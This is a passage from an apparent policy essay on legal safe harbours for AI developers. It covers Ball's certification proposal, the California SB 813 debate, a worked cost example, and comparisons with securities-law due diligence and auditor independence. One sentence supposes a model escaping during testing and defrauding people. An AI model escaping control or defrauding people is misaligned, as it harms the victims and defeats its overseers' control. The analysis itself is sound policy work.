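Calfee and Craswell put both effects in one expression. Let x be the riskiness of the developer's conduct, H(x) the expected harm, and F(x) the chance that a court finds conduct that risky unlawful. When x is at the level that is best for society, the developer's gain from taking slightly more risk is

[1 − F(x)] × H′(x) − F′(x) × H(x)

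where the primes mark rates of increase. The term before the minus sign is the extra harm, discounted by the chance that the developer won't have to pay for it. The term after it is the increased chance of having to pay for all the harm. If the total is positive, the developer takes too little care, and if it is negative, the developer takes too much. Courts that err equally often in each direction don't solve the problem, since the two terms need not cancel out.

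This result complicates the case for a shield. If uncertainty is making developers test too much, legal certainty could reduce testing. If it is making them test too little, there are remedies short of immunity. Calfee and Craswell suggest adjusting damages or moving the legal standard, though they admit courts would struggle to calculate the right correction.

Developers may also value clarity for its own sake. Baker and Raskolnikov write in *Harmful Harmless and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* that large, well-advised corporations will, unsurprisingly, accept less favourable rules as long as the rules are clear. If so, a legislature could offer AI developers a demanding published standard and a modest legal benefit for meeting it. Ball, however, thinks some developers might refuse to join a scheme that gave them only a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care.

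Supporters can also argue that developers have reason to fear their own test results, since a damaging report could help victims in court. Ball describes a similar fear about regulators, saying that companies won't share sensitive information with an intermediary unless they trust that nobody will use it against them. But a developer that avoids testing also takes a legal risk, because a jury may decide that a careful company would have tested. It's hard to know how often companies skip tests for fear of creating evidence, since they have little reason to say so.

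Finally, a voluntary scheme needs to give developers a reason to join, because they pay for the evaluation and the repairs while many of the benefits go to other people. A shield is one possible reward, but the California Senate Judiciary Committee suggested that the trust of customers and government purchasing officers might be enough. Ball himself writes that a certificate's effect on a company's reputation may be worth far more to it than avoiding a standard government fine. If he is right, a legislature that adds a shield may be rewarding evaluations that developers would have sought without one.

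### Ball's private governance proposal

Under Ball's proposal, a government commission would license several private bodies to write safety and security standards and certify developers that meet them. Developers could choose one of these bodies or none, and the body they chose would audit them once a year. Certified developers would be immune from tort claims over harm that other people cause by misusing their models.

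Ball restricts the shield to misuse because he sees AI as a platform, like the telephone network or the electricity grid. A fraud victim can't sue the phone company just because the fraudster used a phone. An electricity company may have to pay for a fire started by its badly maintained lines, but nobody expects it to pay for what customers do with the power. Negligence law normally limits liability to foreseeable harm, but Ball thinks this limit would fail for AI because almost anything a person might do with intelligence is foreseeable. He also worries that victims will sue whoever has the most money. His example is Manus, an AI agent that a Chinese start-up built on models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If Manus hurt someone, Anthropic would be the easiest company to sue, however small its part in the harm.

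AI developers have more control over misuse than electricity companies do, which weakens the comparison between them. An electricity company can do very little about a customer who uses a computer to commit fraud. An AI developer can train its model to refuse and, if it runs the model on its own servers, watch for suspicious requests. Ball includes such monitoring among the safeguards developers should adopt, and he says only the developer can take primary responsibility for this work. He also notes that many protected platform industries are among the most heavily regulated in the country. That history supports combining a shield with compulsory regulation more than it supports offering one to developers that volunteer.

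The proposal has more limits than the first version of SB 813. A developer would lose the shield if it acted recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence, which means carelessness far worse than an ordinary lapse. It would remain liable if its own model escaped during testing and defrauded people. People could still bring claims under consumer protection and civil rights statutes. Ball is also open to capping the shield, for example at $500m of property damage, above which the developer would get only a presumption of reasonable care or no protection. The parents in the epilepsy case could probably still sue, because their daughter was a patient following a chatbot's advice, not the victim of someone else's misuse.

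Ball expects developers to look for the most lenient certifier, and his proposal is meant to discourage this. Suppose companies A and B both choose a lax certifier, C, and one of B's models causes a major disaster. The commission can revoke C's licence, and A then loses its shield along with B. Both companies therefore have a reason to avoid C.

The strength of that reason depends on whether A believes the threat. A saves money every year by using a lenient certifier, and it loses the shield only if C fails badly, the failure comes to light, and the commission acts. If C has certified most of the industry, revoking its licence would expose all those developers to lawsuits at once, so the commission might well hesitate. Ball calls the power to revoke a blunt instrument and wants the commission to use it only for serious misconduct.

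He also presents the scheme as an experiment in which developers' choices between certification and ordinary tort law would show which system works better. But developers don't bear the victims' losses, so a company would choose certification if it was cheaper for the company, even if more people got hurt. High participation would therefore be weak evidence of safety.

### Regulatory markets

Ball took much of his inspiration from *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, but their proposal does not include a legal shield. It would require developers to buy regulatory services from a licensed private regulator, so the government wouldn't need to reward them for taking part.

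The government would decide what the private regulators must achieve, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and leave them to work out how. Private regulators would compete on cost and efficiency but aren't supposed to compete on leniency, since one that missed the government's target could lose its licence. Hadfield and Clark hope the prospect of profit will attract investment in better testing methods, which they think governments are badly placed to invent.

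One proposal uses biological weapons as an example. The government would announce a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed red-teaming company. An expert group would then judge whether the methods of each red-teaming company that applies for a licence justify high confidence that skilled attackers can't use a model to help make certain toxins. The group would review the licensed companies often, and this broad principle might gradually turn into specific measurements.

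This example is harder than the one about cars. A government can compare private regulators by counting road accidents, but it shouldn't wait for biological attacks to make the same comparison. The expert group would have to judge the quality of the testing instead, so the government would still need much of the technical knowledge it had hoped to get from private regulators.

Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that a market for private regulators might not work. If only two or three companies develop a certain kind of AI, they can't support several competing regulators, and frontier AI is uncomfortably close to that. A private regulator might also help its clients cheat, and a government might not spend enough on oversight to notice. They cite as a warning the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which were legally shielded from liability for their errors and had no formal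 government supervision.

Fathom, which sponsored the best-known safe-harbour bill, SB 813, now agrees that evaluation should be compulsory for the gravest risks, rather than encouraged by a reward. In its 2026 post *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, Fathom argues that the stakes are too high to leave participation optional where the danger is a cyberattack, a weapon of mass destruction or loss of control over an AI system. It would keep a voluntary scheme for ordinary harm to people and property, with market advantage, access to insurance and "legal clarity" as the incentives.

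### What a protected developer does next

A shield changes what a developer does after the evaluation as well as before it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's main objection to the first version of SB 813 was that once a model had its certificate, the developer would have little economic reason to look for new dangers or to spend money on precautions that the certifier didn't require. The committee predicted a "check-the-box" approach to safety.

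The committee's driverless-car example shows most clearly how a legal shield could discourage testing. The company knowingly put faulty cars on the road and escaped liability for a pedestrian's death. Its legal position would have been even safer if it had never looked for faults, because then nobody could have shown that it meant any harm. Ordinary negligence law creates the opposite incentive, because failing to look can itself be careless. Under SB 813, the only sanction in this example was that the certifier might lose its licence, which wouldn't help the pedestrian's family.

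The committee applied the same reasoning to companion chatbots. Another California bill, SB 243, was about to let families sue over certain harms, but SB 813 would have blocked the claim if a certified chatbot encouraged someone to commit suicide. The committee also compared SB 813 with SB 1047, a frontier AI safety bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have set a minimum level of care, whereas the committee thought SB 813 would have set a maximum, because developers would do just enough to keep their certificates.

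The committee offered no data for these predictions and somewhat overstated them. A certified developer would still care about its customers, its reputation and the risk of losing its certificate. But the certifier can withdraw a certificate only if it learns of a problem, and the developer usually finds out first.

The Consumer Attorneys point out that courts can already take a certificate into account. If a jury gives a thorough evaluation more weight than a superficial one, developers already have a reason to choose the thorough one. A shield that treats every valid certificate alike removes that reason. But a developer can't know in advance how much weight a jury will give an evaluation, which weakens this argument.

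Supporters of the bill mostly gave reasons to let private experts write the standards, which don't explain why a developer would keep looking for dangers once it had a certificate. A group of academics and civil society experts told the committee that AI changes too quickly for traditional agencies to regulate, and that independent experts could set strong standards while remaining accountable to the government. Senator McNerney said the bill would raise standards without burying developers in "endless red tape".

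Ball's proposal handles this better, because a developer that knew of a serious danger and ignored it would probably count as reckless and lose its shield. But the proposal would still protect a developer that was merely careless, such as one that never checked whether an update had weakened the model's safeguards.

Several of the bill's opponents wanted the state to require evaluation instead. The coalition that included Tech Equity told the committee that legislators should regulate AI developers like the makers of other potentially dangerous products.

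### Why economists usually want regulation and liability together

Under a shield, a developer that meets a standard no longer has to worry about lawsuits, so the standard replaces liability. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, found that it is generally better to have both.

In Steven Shavell's model, each company knows how much harm its own activity could cause. The regulator knows only the range across all companies, so it has to set one standard for everyone. Without liability, the standard is too strict for the safest companies and too lax for the most dangerous. Liability alone makes dangerous companies take more care than safe ones, but still too little, because some victims never sue and some defendants can't pay. When regulation and liability are combined, the standard sets a minimum and the threat of lawsuits pushes the more dangerous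 companies above it.

An earlier version, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983), includes a numerical example in which an accident would cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm, depending on the company. With regulation alone, the best standard requires every company to spend $86.12 on precautions. If companies are also liable, have $80,000 in assets, and face a 90% chance of a lawsuit after an accident, the best standard falls to $70. Only companies that would cause less than about $13,000 of harm then spend just the minimum, while the threat of a lawsuit leads the others to spend more.

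If a legislature gave immunity to every company that met the $70 standard, companies that would otherwise spend more would cut their spending to $70 as well. The regulator could raise the standard back to $86.12, but it would then again require too much of some companies and too little of others. Complying with regulation generally doesn't give a company immunity from liability, which Shavell takes as a sign that the law roughly follows the model's logic.

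An important exception arises when companies have only $60,000 and victims sue half the time. Liability is then too weak to make any company exceed the standard, and regulation alone does equally well. Something similar could happen if an AI catastrophe cost more than the developer was worth. A shield would do less damage to safety in that case, because the threat of lawsuits would have little effect anyway. It would also give the developer less reason to pay for an evaluation, because the developer would not expect to pay the full damages even without a shield.

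In Shavell's model, a regulator that knows about a danger companies underestimate is justified in setting a stricter standard, sometimes one strict enough that liability adds nothing. An outside evaluator that has tested many developers' AI models might have this kind of knowledge.

### A worked example

An example with invented figures makes it easier to see when a shield would help. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of containing a flaw that would cause $200m of harm, so the expected harm is $20m. A thorough evaluation costs $3m and finds 80% of such flaws, while a lax one costs $0.5m and finds 10%. The developer must fix any flaw the evaluator finds, which costs $5m. The developer expects to pay a share L of any harm that occurs. L is below 100% because some victims won't sue, some will lose, and the developer may not be able to pay everyone who wins.

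The thorough evaluation has an 8% chance of finding a flaw (10% × 80%), so the expected repair bill is $0.4m. The remaining 2% chance of an undetected flaw means $4m of expected harm. The table gives the same calculation for each choice.

| Choice | Evaluation | Expected repairs | Remaining expected harm | Total expected cost | Developer's expected cost without a shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
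| No evaluation | $0 | $0 | $20m | $20m | $20m × L |
| Lax evaluation | $0.5m | $0.05m | $18m | $18.55m | $0.55m + $18m × L |
| Thorough evaluation | $3m | $0.4m | $4m | $7.4m | $3.4m + $4m × L |

The thorough evaluation is clearly best for society. Without a shield, the developer prefers it to no evaluation only if L is above 21.25%, because $3.4m + $4m × L is then less than $20m × L. The lax evaluation is never the developer's cheapest option, because it costs less than no evaluation only if L is above 27.5%, and the thorough one then costs even less.

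Now suppose any evaluation gives complete immunity. The developer owes victims nothing whether it pays $3.4m for the thorough evaluation or $0.55m for the lax one, so it chooses the lax one. The total expected cost is $18.55m, compared with $7.4m if it had kept testing thoroughly.

If only the thorough evaluation earns immunity, the developer compares $3.4m with the $20m × L it would expect to pay without testing, and chooses the thorough evaluation when L is above 17%. It would choose that evaluation even without a shield when L is above 21.25%, so the shield changes its decision only when L is between 17% and 21.25%.

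| Share of harm the developer expects to pay | No shield | Any evaluation gives immunity | Only a thorough evaluation gives immunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | No evaluation; total cost $20m | Lax; $18.55m | No evaluation; $20m |
| 19% | No evaluation; $20m | Lax; $18.55m | Thorough; $7.4m |
| 50% | Thorough; $7.4m | Lax; $18.55m | Thorough; $7.4m |

Even the badly designed shield helps a little when L is 10% or 19%, because a lax evaluation is better than none, but the harm it does when L is 50% is far greater. The strict shield is very useful at 19% and does nothing for safety at 10% or 50%. At 50%, the developer would have tested thoroughly anyway and expected to pay victims $2m of the remaining $4m, but with the shield it pays them nothing.

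### Which assumptions matter most

The strict shield helps only in a narrow range, mainly because a developer that tests thoroughly has already removed most of its liability by fixing the flaws the evaluator found. Immunity is worth only what the developer would still have owed for the flaws the evaluator missed, which is $4m × L, and it would be worth nothing if the evaluator missed none.

The shield has more influence on developers when the evaluation is worse, because the reward is larger when the evaluation misses more flaws. This is an uncomfortable feature of the whole idea. If the $3m evaluation found only half the flaws, the strict shield would change the developer's decision when L was anywhere from about 16% to 34%, but victims would have to bear all of the remaining $10m of expected harm.

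The case for a shield is also stronger when good evaluations are expensive. If the thorough evaluation still found 80% of flaws but cost $10m, the developer would buy it without a shield only if L was above about 70%. The strict shield would lower that figure to about 55%. The case is weaker when the possible harm is very large and the developer can pay for it. With $2bn of harm and the original prices, the developer would choose the thorough evaluation without a shield as long as it expected to pay slightly more than 2% of the harm.

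The example also assumes that testing doesn't affect L. The trial lawyers' argument implies that a thorough evaluation should lower L by impressing a jury, which would make a shield less necessary. But a developer may fear that the evaluator's report would give victims evidence and so raise L. Suppose L is 25%, so that the developer expects to pay $5m without testing and $4.4m with a thorough test. If the report raised L to 50%, the expected cost with the thorough test would be $5.4m, and the developer would skip the test. A strict shield would make the test worthwhile again by reducing that cost to $3.4m. A rule that kept the report out of court would also do so, by returning the cost to $4.4m. Under that rule, victims would keep their right to sue but lose some of their evidence.

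Suppose that after a thorough evaluation, the developer could also spend $0.5m on monitoring the model in use and catch half the flaws the evaluator missed. This would prevent $2m of expected harm and add $0.05m in expected repair costs. A liable developer would pay for the monitoring if L was above 27.5%, and the total expected cost would fall from $7.4m to $5.95m. An immune developer would have no financial reason to do it. Even a shield that requires a thorough evaluation can therefore make the public worse off, which is the committee's objection.

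The most important assumption is that a court or licensing body can tell a thorough evaluation from a lax one. In the example, everyone knows that the thorough evaluation finds eight times as many flaws. In practice, a court or licensing body would see a certificate and a report from each evaluation. Most models would cause no disaster whichever evaluation they had passed, so outcomes would rarely show which was more thorough. If the court or licensing body can't tell the difference, developers have a strong incentive to buy the cheaper certificate, and any evaluation can earn a shield meant only for thorough ones.

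## What does securities law show about rewarding due diligence?

American courts already judge whether checks were thorough when investors sue over false statements in a sale of shares or bonds. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 protects the banks, directors and accountants involved in the sale if they can prove they checked carefully. It does not protect the company selling the securities in this way, and an AI developer is more like that company than like the bank.

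### Who pays for a false registration statement

A company that wants to sell securities to the American public normally files a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, including a prospectus that describes its business and finances. The U.S. Code's *Civil liabilities on account of false registration statement*, the current version of section 11, lets a buyer sue if the statement, when it took effect, contained a material falsehood or omitted a material fact that investors needed to avoid being misled. A fact is material if a prudent investor ought to know it before buying. The buyer doesn't have to prove that anyone lied or was careless, and usually doesn't have to have relied on the statement.

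Investors can sue the company (the issuer), everyone who signed the statement, every director, and every underwriter, meaning an investment bank that helps sell the securities or buys them from the issuer to resell. Accountants and other professionals are liable only for the parts they agreed to certify. Damages are roughly the fall in the security's value, capped at the public offering price. A defendant can reduce the damages by proving that something other than the falsehood caused the fall.

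Every defendant except the issuer has a due diligence defence. The issuer knows its own business best and receives the money from the sale. If it could keep that money whenever its mistake was honest, investors would pay for the mistake. Underwriters know less, but they can refuse to sell the securities until the issuer answers their questions. According to *In Re WorldCom, Inc. Securities Litigation* (Cote, 2004), Congress made underwriters liable so that they would have a reason to investigate, but rejected the idea that they should insure investors against every error.

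What a defendant must prove depends on whether an expert, usually an auditor, certified the part of the document that was false.

| Defendant | Parts certified by an expert | Everything else |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | No due diligence defence | No due diligence defence |
| Underwriters, directors and other signers | They did not believe the part was false and had no reasonable ground to | They investigated reasonably, and then believed on reasonable grounds that it was true |
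| The expert | It investigated its own part reasonably, and then believed on reasonable grounds that it was true | Not liable |

A bank can rely on an audit without repeating it, but has to check for itself anything the auditor didn't certify. In both cases the test is what a prudent person would do when managing their own property. The defendant has to prove it met this standard, whereas in an ordinary negligence case the victim has to prove carelessness.

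### Asking questions was not enough

It was unclear what counted as a reasonable investigation under the Securities Act of 1933 until McLean (1968) ruled in *Escott v. BarChris Construction Corp*, a case about the collapse of a company that built bowling alleys. He could find no earlier decision directly on the point, though the Act was 35 years old.

BarChris sold bonds in May 1961 and filed for bankruptcy protection in October 1962. Its prospectus claimed a backlog of $6.9m in orders, when the correct figure was $2.4m. It also failed to mention that customers were falling behind on their payments and that the company would use about $1m of investors' money to pay old debts.

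The lead underwriter, Drexel, had done some checking. One of its partners and its lawyer attended long meetings with BarChris and asked sensible questions. The lawyer insisted that the backlog figure be "hard and fast", and the company's representatives agreed. He asked whether BarChris might have to take back alleys from customers who couldn't pay, and the treasurer told him no. A junior lawyer then spent a day at BarChris's office, mostly reading board minutes. He asked for the major contracts, was told there was no file of them, and could later remember seeing only an insurance policy. Nobody had written up the minutes of the executive committee's recent meetings, and the lawyers accepted an assurance that the meetings had been routine. The treasurer's notes showed that the committee had discussed late-paying customers and twelve alleys that BarChris was building, or about to build, without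 a contract.

McLean found that Drexel honestly believed the prospectus but had no reasonable ground for its belief, because it had made almost no attempt to verify what the company's managers told it. He reasoned that making underwriters liable would give investors no extra protection if underwriters could take managers at their word. The other seven underwriters, who had relied on Drexel, also lost.

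An AI evaluator that interviews a developer's staff and reads the documents they choose to provide is in much the same position as Drexel's lawyers. The backlog figure was easy to check against the contracts, and McLean thought that anyone who could easily check a fact should do so. He didn't expect the lawyers to carry out an audit.

McLean also required more of people who knew more. One outside director, a banker named Auslander, had joined the board a month before the sale and signed for the final document without seeing it. McLean held him liable for the unaudited parts but not for the audited 1960 figures, because Auslander trusted the auditor and had no reason for doubt. The treasurer had no defence even for the audited figures, because he knew facts that made some of them wrong.

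The auditor, Peat Marwick, also failed to prove its defence. It had given most of the work to a man of about thirty who wasn't yet a certified accountant and had never audited a bowling company. He counted an alley called Heavenly Lanes as sold without realising that it was Capitol Lanes, which BarChris was running itself. His firm's papers recorded insurance for Capitol Lanes and money advanced for operating an alley. He returned in May 1961 to check for changes, but found none of the problems in a review that took 20½ hours. McLean wrote that "it is not always sufficient merely to ask questions."

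McLean could judge the auditor's work because accountants had professional standards and Peat Marwick had a written programme for the review, parts of which the auditor had skipped. A judge assessing an AI evaluation would have much less to compare it with. If AI auditing still lacks settled procedures, as the trade groups opposing AB 1405 argued, a court could easily mistake a weak evaluation for normal practice.

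### When an audit stops protecting the people who rely on it

WorldCom, an American telecommunications company, sold $5bn of bonds in May 2000 and $11.9bn in May 2001. It admitted in June 2002 that it had disguised billions of dollars of ordinary expenses as investments, and it went bankrupt the next month. Its corrected accounts showed a deficit of about $20bn instead of net equity of about $50bn. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the annual accounts, and the banks that underwrote the bonds argued that they were entitled to rely on Andersen.

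Cote refused to decide the case for the banks without a trial. She agreed that underwriters may normally rely on an audit, but not if they come across a "red flag", meaning information that would strip them of confidence in the audited figures. WorldCom's largest expense was its line costs, the cost of carrying calls and data. The investors calculated that these costs were a much smaller share of revenue than at its two closest competitors, AT&T and Sprint. Cote held that a jury could find that a prudent banker would have asked why. The banks argued that the figures were public and that nobody else had said publicly that they suspected fraud, but she expected the banks to apply their own expertise to what they read.

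Judge Cote didn't treat every worrying fact as a red flag. WorldCom's chief executive, Bernard Ebbers, had borrowed heavily against his shares and faced ruin if their price fell, and the banks knew it. Cote ruled that his debts gave him a motive for fraud but gave the banks no reason to think he would commit it.

An underwriter that sees a red flag can regain its protection by investigating. Cote describes an earlier case in which the underwriters of Software Toolworks found a memo suggesting that the company had backdated a sales contract. They demanded an explanation from the auditor, insisted on written confirmation of particular contracts, and checked the accounting method with other accounting firms. The court upheld their reliance on the audit. The court was less lenient about a later set of sales worth $7m, for which the underwriters had done little more than accept the company's assurances.

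The banks in the WorldCom case also relied on Andersen's "comfort letters" about the unaudited quarterly figures. In such a letter, an auditor reports that a limited review found nothing that needs correcting. Cote held that the letters were important evidence of diligence but couldn't establish the defence alone. The SEC had made this distinction in 1979. It wanted auditors to review quarterly figures, so it exempted those reviews from section 11, but it didn't let underwriters and directors treat them as an expert's certification. A legislature could copy this arrangement for AI by protecting evaluators who do quick, limited tests without letting developers rely on the results alone as a defence.

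The banks' recorded investigation in 2001 consisted of a few telephone calls and a review of board minutes, a credit agreement, public filings and press releases. But several of the banks had lowered their internal credit ratings for WorldCom that February, and J.P. Morgan, one of the lead underwriters, was buying protection against a WorldCom default. The investors argued that banks with these worries should have asked harder questions before selling the bonds.

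The banks also argued that no reasonable investigation could have uncovered the fraud, because WorldCom's managers had hidden it from everyone. Cote held that an underwriter still has to investigate, because nobody can know what an investigation that never happened would have found. An underwriter that investigates reasonably keeps its defence even if it misses the fraud. This is a sensible rule for AI evaluations, which will miss some dangers however well the evaluators work, because it rewards a developer or evaluator for the quality of its effort rather than for a lucky result.

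### The settlements

The banks settled before a jury could decide whether they had been diligent enough. Citigroup, whose subsidiary was the other lead underwriter, had agreed to pay $2.575bn before Cote's ruling, according to BLB&G's *In re WorldCom, Inc. Securities Litigation*, a page by the investors' lawyers. PropertyCasualty360's *WorldCom Directors to Pay $6.1B* (2005) reports that J.P. Morgan later paid $2bn and Deutsche Bank $325m. In all, 17 underwriters paid more than $6bn. Andersen and WorldCom's former directors and officers contributed only about $126m, according to Longstreth's *Breaking the Banks* (2005).

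The banks had earned about $85m in fees from the bonds, according to the blog post *JP Morgan Chase settles WorldCom class action*. About $5bn of the settlement, nearly sixty times the fees, went to bond investors, who recovered about 50 cents for each dollar they had lost. Investors in such cases typically recover a few cents on the dollar, according to the business publication CFO.

These sums are a poor measure of the price of weak due diligence. Citigroup was also settling fraud claims over one of its analysts, whose reports had urged investors to buy WorldCom securities. The banks paid so much partly because they were the defendants with money. WorldCom, which had no due diligence defence, was not a defendant because it was bankrupt. If an AI developer couldn't pay after a very large accident, few evaluators would have a bank's resources to make up the difference.

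### Does the defence make underwriters check more carefully?

There is very little direct evidence. Section 11 has covered registered offerings since 1933, so researchers have no obvious group of comparable underwriters who worked without it. Underwriters' checks are also private until someone sues.

Carol Simon's *The Effect of the 1933 Securities Act on Investor Information and the Performance of New Issues* (1989) is the closest thing to a before-and-after test. Simon found that returns on new issues varied less after the Act, and that investors in new issues outside the New York Stock Exchange did better on average. But the Act introduced compulsory disclosure at the same time as the new liability, so we can't credit the improvement to the liability alone, let alone to the due diligence defence.

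Court records suggest that knowing about the due diligence defence didn't guarantee a thorough investigation. Cote quotes a 1998 J.P. Morgan guide that explained it to staff and warned them not to take an issuer's statements at face value. According to the guide, due diligence also protected the bank's reputation and the price of the securities, so the bank had reasons to investigate apart from the law. Yet the only written record of the underwriters' investigation for WorldCom's 2000 offering covers about a week and describes one telephone conversation with the finance chief and a review of documents. J.P. Morgan, one of the underwriters, was relying on the lead underwriter's work.

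The underwriters in *Weinberger v. Jackson*, a 1990 case that Cote also describes, did far more. They held over twenty meetings with managers and questioned the issuer's suppliers, customers and distributors, and they won without a trial. This suggests that courts can recognise good work, but it can't show how much of that work the underwriters would have done anyway.

The time available for due diligence has also shrunk. In the early 1980s the SEC began to let large, established companies register securities once and sell them later in batches, sometimes within hours of choosing an underwriter. *Outside Director Liability for Shelf Offerings* (2009) notes that these "shelf" offerings leave less time for due diligence, though there is also less new information to review. Underwriters warned the SEC that an issuer in a hurry might prefer a bank willing to do less checking. An AI developer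 with a release date would face the same temptation to engage in this form of opinion shopping.

Some commentators wanted the SEC to give underwriters a safe harbour for older company reports that issuers incorporated into these faster offerings. The SEC refused and instead published a list of circumstances for courts to consider. It advised underwriters to study likely clients continuously, so that they would already know a company well when it wanted to sell securities. The legal standard stayed the same, but several scholars whom Cote quotes doubted that banks were still meeting it. Frank Partnoy, a law professor, wrote in 2001 that disinterested checking in advance was the exception in shelf offerings. These are informed opinions, but nobody in the debate seems to have measured underwriters' checks.

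The SEC may soon let more companies make quick offerings. In May 2026, it proposed letting companies use the short registration form for unlimited sales immediately after first listing their shares (Dunshee, 2026). The SEC estimates that the number of issuers eligible for the full set of benefits could grow by more than 200%, according to Husch Blackwell's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Reforms to Public Company Securities Offerings and Reporting Requirements*. If the SEC adopts the proposals, underwriters will sometimes have much less time to check companies with hardly any public record.

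### Protection for forecasts

Securities law does protect issuers themselves in one important situation, when they make forecasts. Executives used to complain that lawyers sued for fraud whenever a forecast turned out wrong and the share price fell, so it was safer not to publish any. In the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, Congress created a safe harbour for forward-looking statements, such as predictions of sales or profits.

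A company can qualify in two main ways. It can label the statement as forward-looking and attach "meaningful cautionary statements" identifying important factors that could make actual results materially different. Otherwise, it is protected unless the investor proves that whoever made the forecast actually knew it was false or misleading. Because the statute joins these routes with "or", courts have generally held that adequate warnings protect a forecast even if the company knew it was false or misleading.

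The protection doesn't cover statements in financial accounts prepared under standard accounting rules, or forecasts made in an initial public offering, when investors know least about the company. A safe harbour for AI developers, by contrast, would often cover a new model from the day of its release, when the public has the least experience of it.

The safe harbour seems to have led companies to issue more forecasts. *The Impact of Securities Litigation Reform on the Disclosure of Forward-Looking Information by High Technology Firms* (Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson, 2001) compared technology and pharmaceutical companies before and after the Act. In the first year after it passed, more of the companies issued earnings and sales forecasts, and the average number of forecasts rose. This is decent evidence that companies respond to legal protection. However, the study covers a short period in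 a few industries during a stock market boom, and issuing more forecasts doesn't necessarily leave investors better informed.

Evidence on whether the warnings are boilerplate is mixed, despite the usual complaint that they are. In *Carrot or Stick?* (2016), Nelson and Pritchard studied the risk warnings in companies' annual reports before and after the SEC made them compulsory in 2005. While the warnings were voluntary, companies at greater risk of lawsuits listed more risks, changed the wording more from year to year, and wrote more readably than companies at lower risk of lawsuits. Once the SEC required the warnings, the second group improved and the gap narrowed.

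This result fits the earlier worked example, in which even a strict shield did not change the behaviour of a developer that expected to pay for only 10% of the harm. A compulsory rule applies to such companies too. But a risk warning costs a company much less than a thorough AI evaluation, so the comparison can't show how many developers would pay for an evaluation.

Courts have disagreed about how specific a warning must be. In *Harris v. Ivax* (1999), a federal appeals court protected a drug company whose warnings had not mentioned the loss investors complained about, a large write-down in the value of businesses it had bought. The court thought it was enough to warn investors of risks of similar significance. The rule is practical because nobody can list every way a forecast might fail, but it also makes a long, standard list of warnings more useful to companies.

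Another appeals court was stricter in *Asher v. Baxter International* (2004). Baxter, a medical products company, had published warnings specific to its business. The court still refused to dismiss the case, because it couldn't tell without internal evidence whether Baxter had named the risks it considered most important at the time. The warnings had also stayed the same while, according to the investors, the risks changed. This is awkward for defendants, because one purpose of the safe harbour was to end weak cases before companies had to hand over internal documents.

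In *Slayton v. American Express* (2010), investors sued after American Express predicted that its losses on risky bonds would fall, then took a charge of more than $800m. The appeals court found American Express's warnings too vague, partly because the company had kept the same wording after learning of new problems. The safe harbour still protected the company because the investors hadn't adequately alleged that it actually knew its prediction was false.

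The same thing could easily happen with AI evaluations. A developer might keep submitting the same standard report while its models become more capable and the risks change. A judge could spot the repetition by comparing two reports, but would need the developer's internal test results to see which dangers the reports left out. If the safe harbour also protects any developer that didn't actually know of the danger, as the second route does for forecasts, the quality of the report may hardly matter.

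### Is an AI developer more like the issuer or the underwriter?

A developer is in the same position as the issuer in a securities sale, because it builds the model, knows more about it than anyone else, and earns the revenue from it. The AI evaluator's role is closer to the auditor's, and a hospital or taxi company that offers a certified model to the public is somewhat like an underwriter. On this comparison, section 11 offers a precedent for protecting the hospital or taxi company when it reasonably relies on an evaluation, but none for protecting the developer. WorldCom could not have defeated a section 11 claim by pointing out that Andersen had approved its accounts.

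A 2025 amendment to California's SB 813 moved in the opposite direction by removing protection for users of certified models while keeping some for developers. Section 11's treatment of warning signs would have handled the California Senate Judiciary Committee's driverless-car example better. Under the WorldCom rule, the car company could not have kept relying on the certificate once it noticed the faults.

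The best reply is that section 11 imposes liability for misstatements, whereas an injured person sues an AI developer over physical harm. If BarChris had described all its troubles honestly and then gone bankrupt, its investors would have had no claim under section 11. An issuer also can never owe a buyer more than the offering price, so its liability works rather like a partial refund. A developer could owe far more than it earned from the customer involved, for an injury that a hospital, a criminal or the victim helped cause. It would be harsh to make the developer pay for the whole injury however careful it had been, and section 11 does not require that.

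This reply is right about strict liability, but it gives little support to the shield. A developer that took reasonable care already wins a negligence case. It therefore has the defence that securities law denies to issuers, and its position is better than an underwriter's because the victim has to prove carelessness. A presumption of due care would move the law still further from section 11. Disclosure also protects an honest issuer for a reason that often doesn't apply to AI. Investors who know the risks can refuse to buy or can pay less, but a pedestrian hit by a driverless car had no such choice.

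Section 11 also doesn't protect anyone merely for holding a certificate. Even an underwriter relying on an audit may have to show a jury what it knew and why it didn't ask more. An AI safe harbour modelled on section 11 would make the developer prove that the evaluator had checked the developer's claims against original records and test results and followed up any warning signs. That would be a much better test of diligence than a valid certificate, but it would also lead to the long, expensive arguments about the evaluation that developers want a safe harbour to spare them.

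## What happens when a company chooses and pays its own evaluator?

An evaluator that depends on a company for its next contract has a reason to judge that company leniently. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports the best experiment on this problem. When factories in India hired their own environmental auditors, the auditors falsely reported about 29% of pollution readings as within the legal limit. When someone else chose and paid the auditors and re-checked their readings, false reports fell by about 80%. American accounting reforms have still left companies to choose and pay their own auditors, and most AI evaluators still depend on the developers they evaluate.

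### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved WorldCom's false accounts, also audited Enron, an energy-trading company. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25m for its audit and $27m for other work, including consulting and tax advice. Andersen had also taken over much of Enron's internal auditing in the 1990s, so it was partly checking its own work.

Enron hid debts and losses in separate entities, several of them connected to partnerships run by its finance chief, Andrew Fastow. Under the accounting rules of the time, Enron could leave such an entity out of its own accounts if outsiders controlled it and had supplied at least 3% of its capital at their own risk. One entity, Chewco, failed this test because an Enron partnership had put up collateral for part of the supposedly outside money. Other entities, the Raptors, promised to cover losses on Enron's investments,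 but largely with Enron's own shares. When the investments and the shares both lost value, the Raptors couldn't pay.

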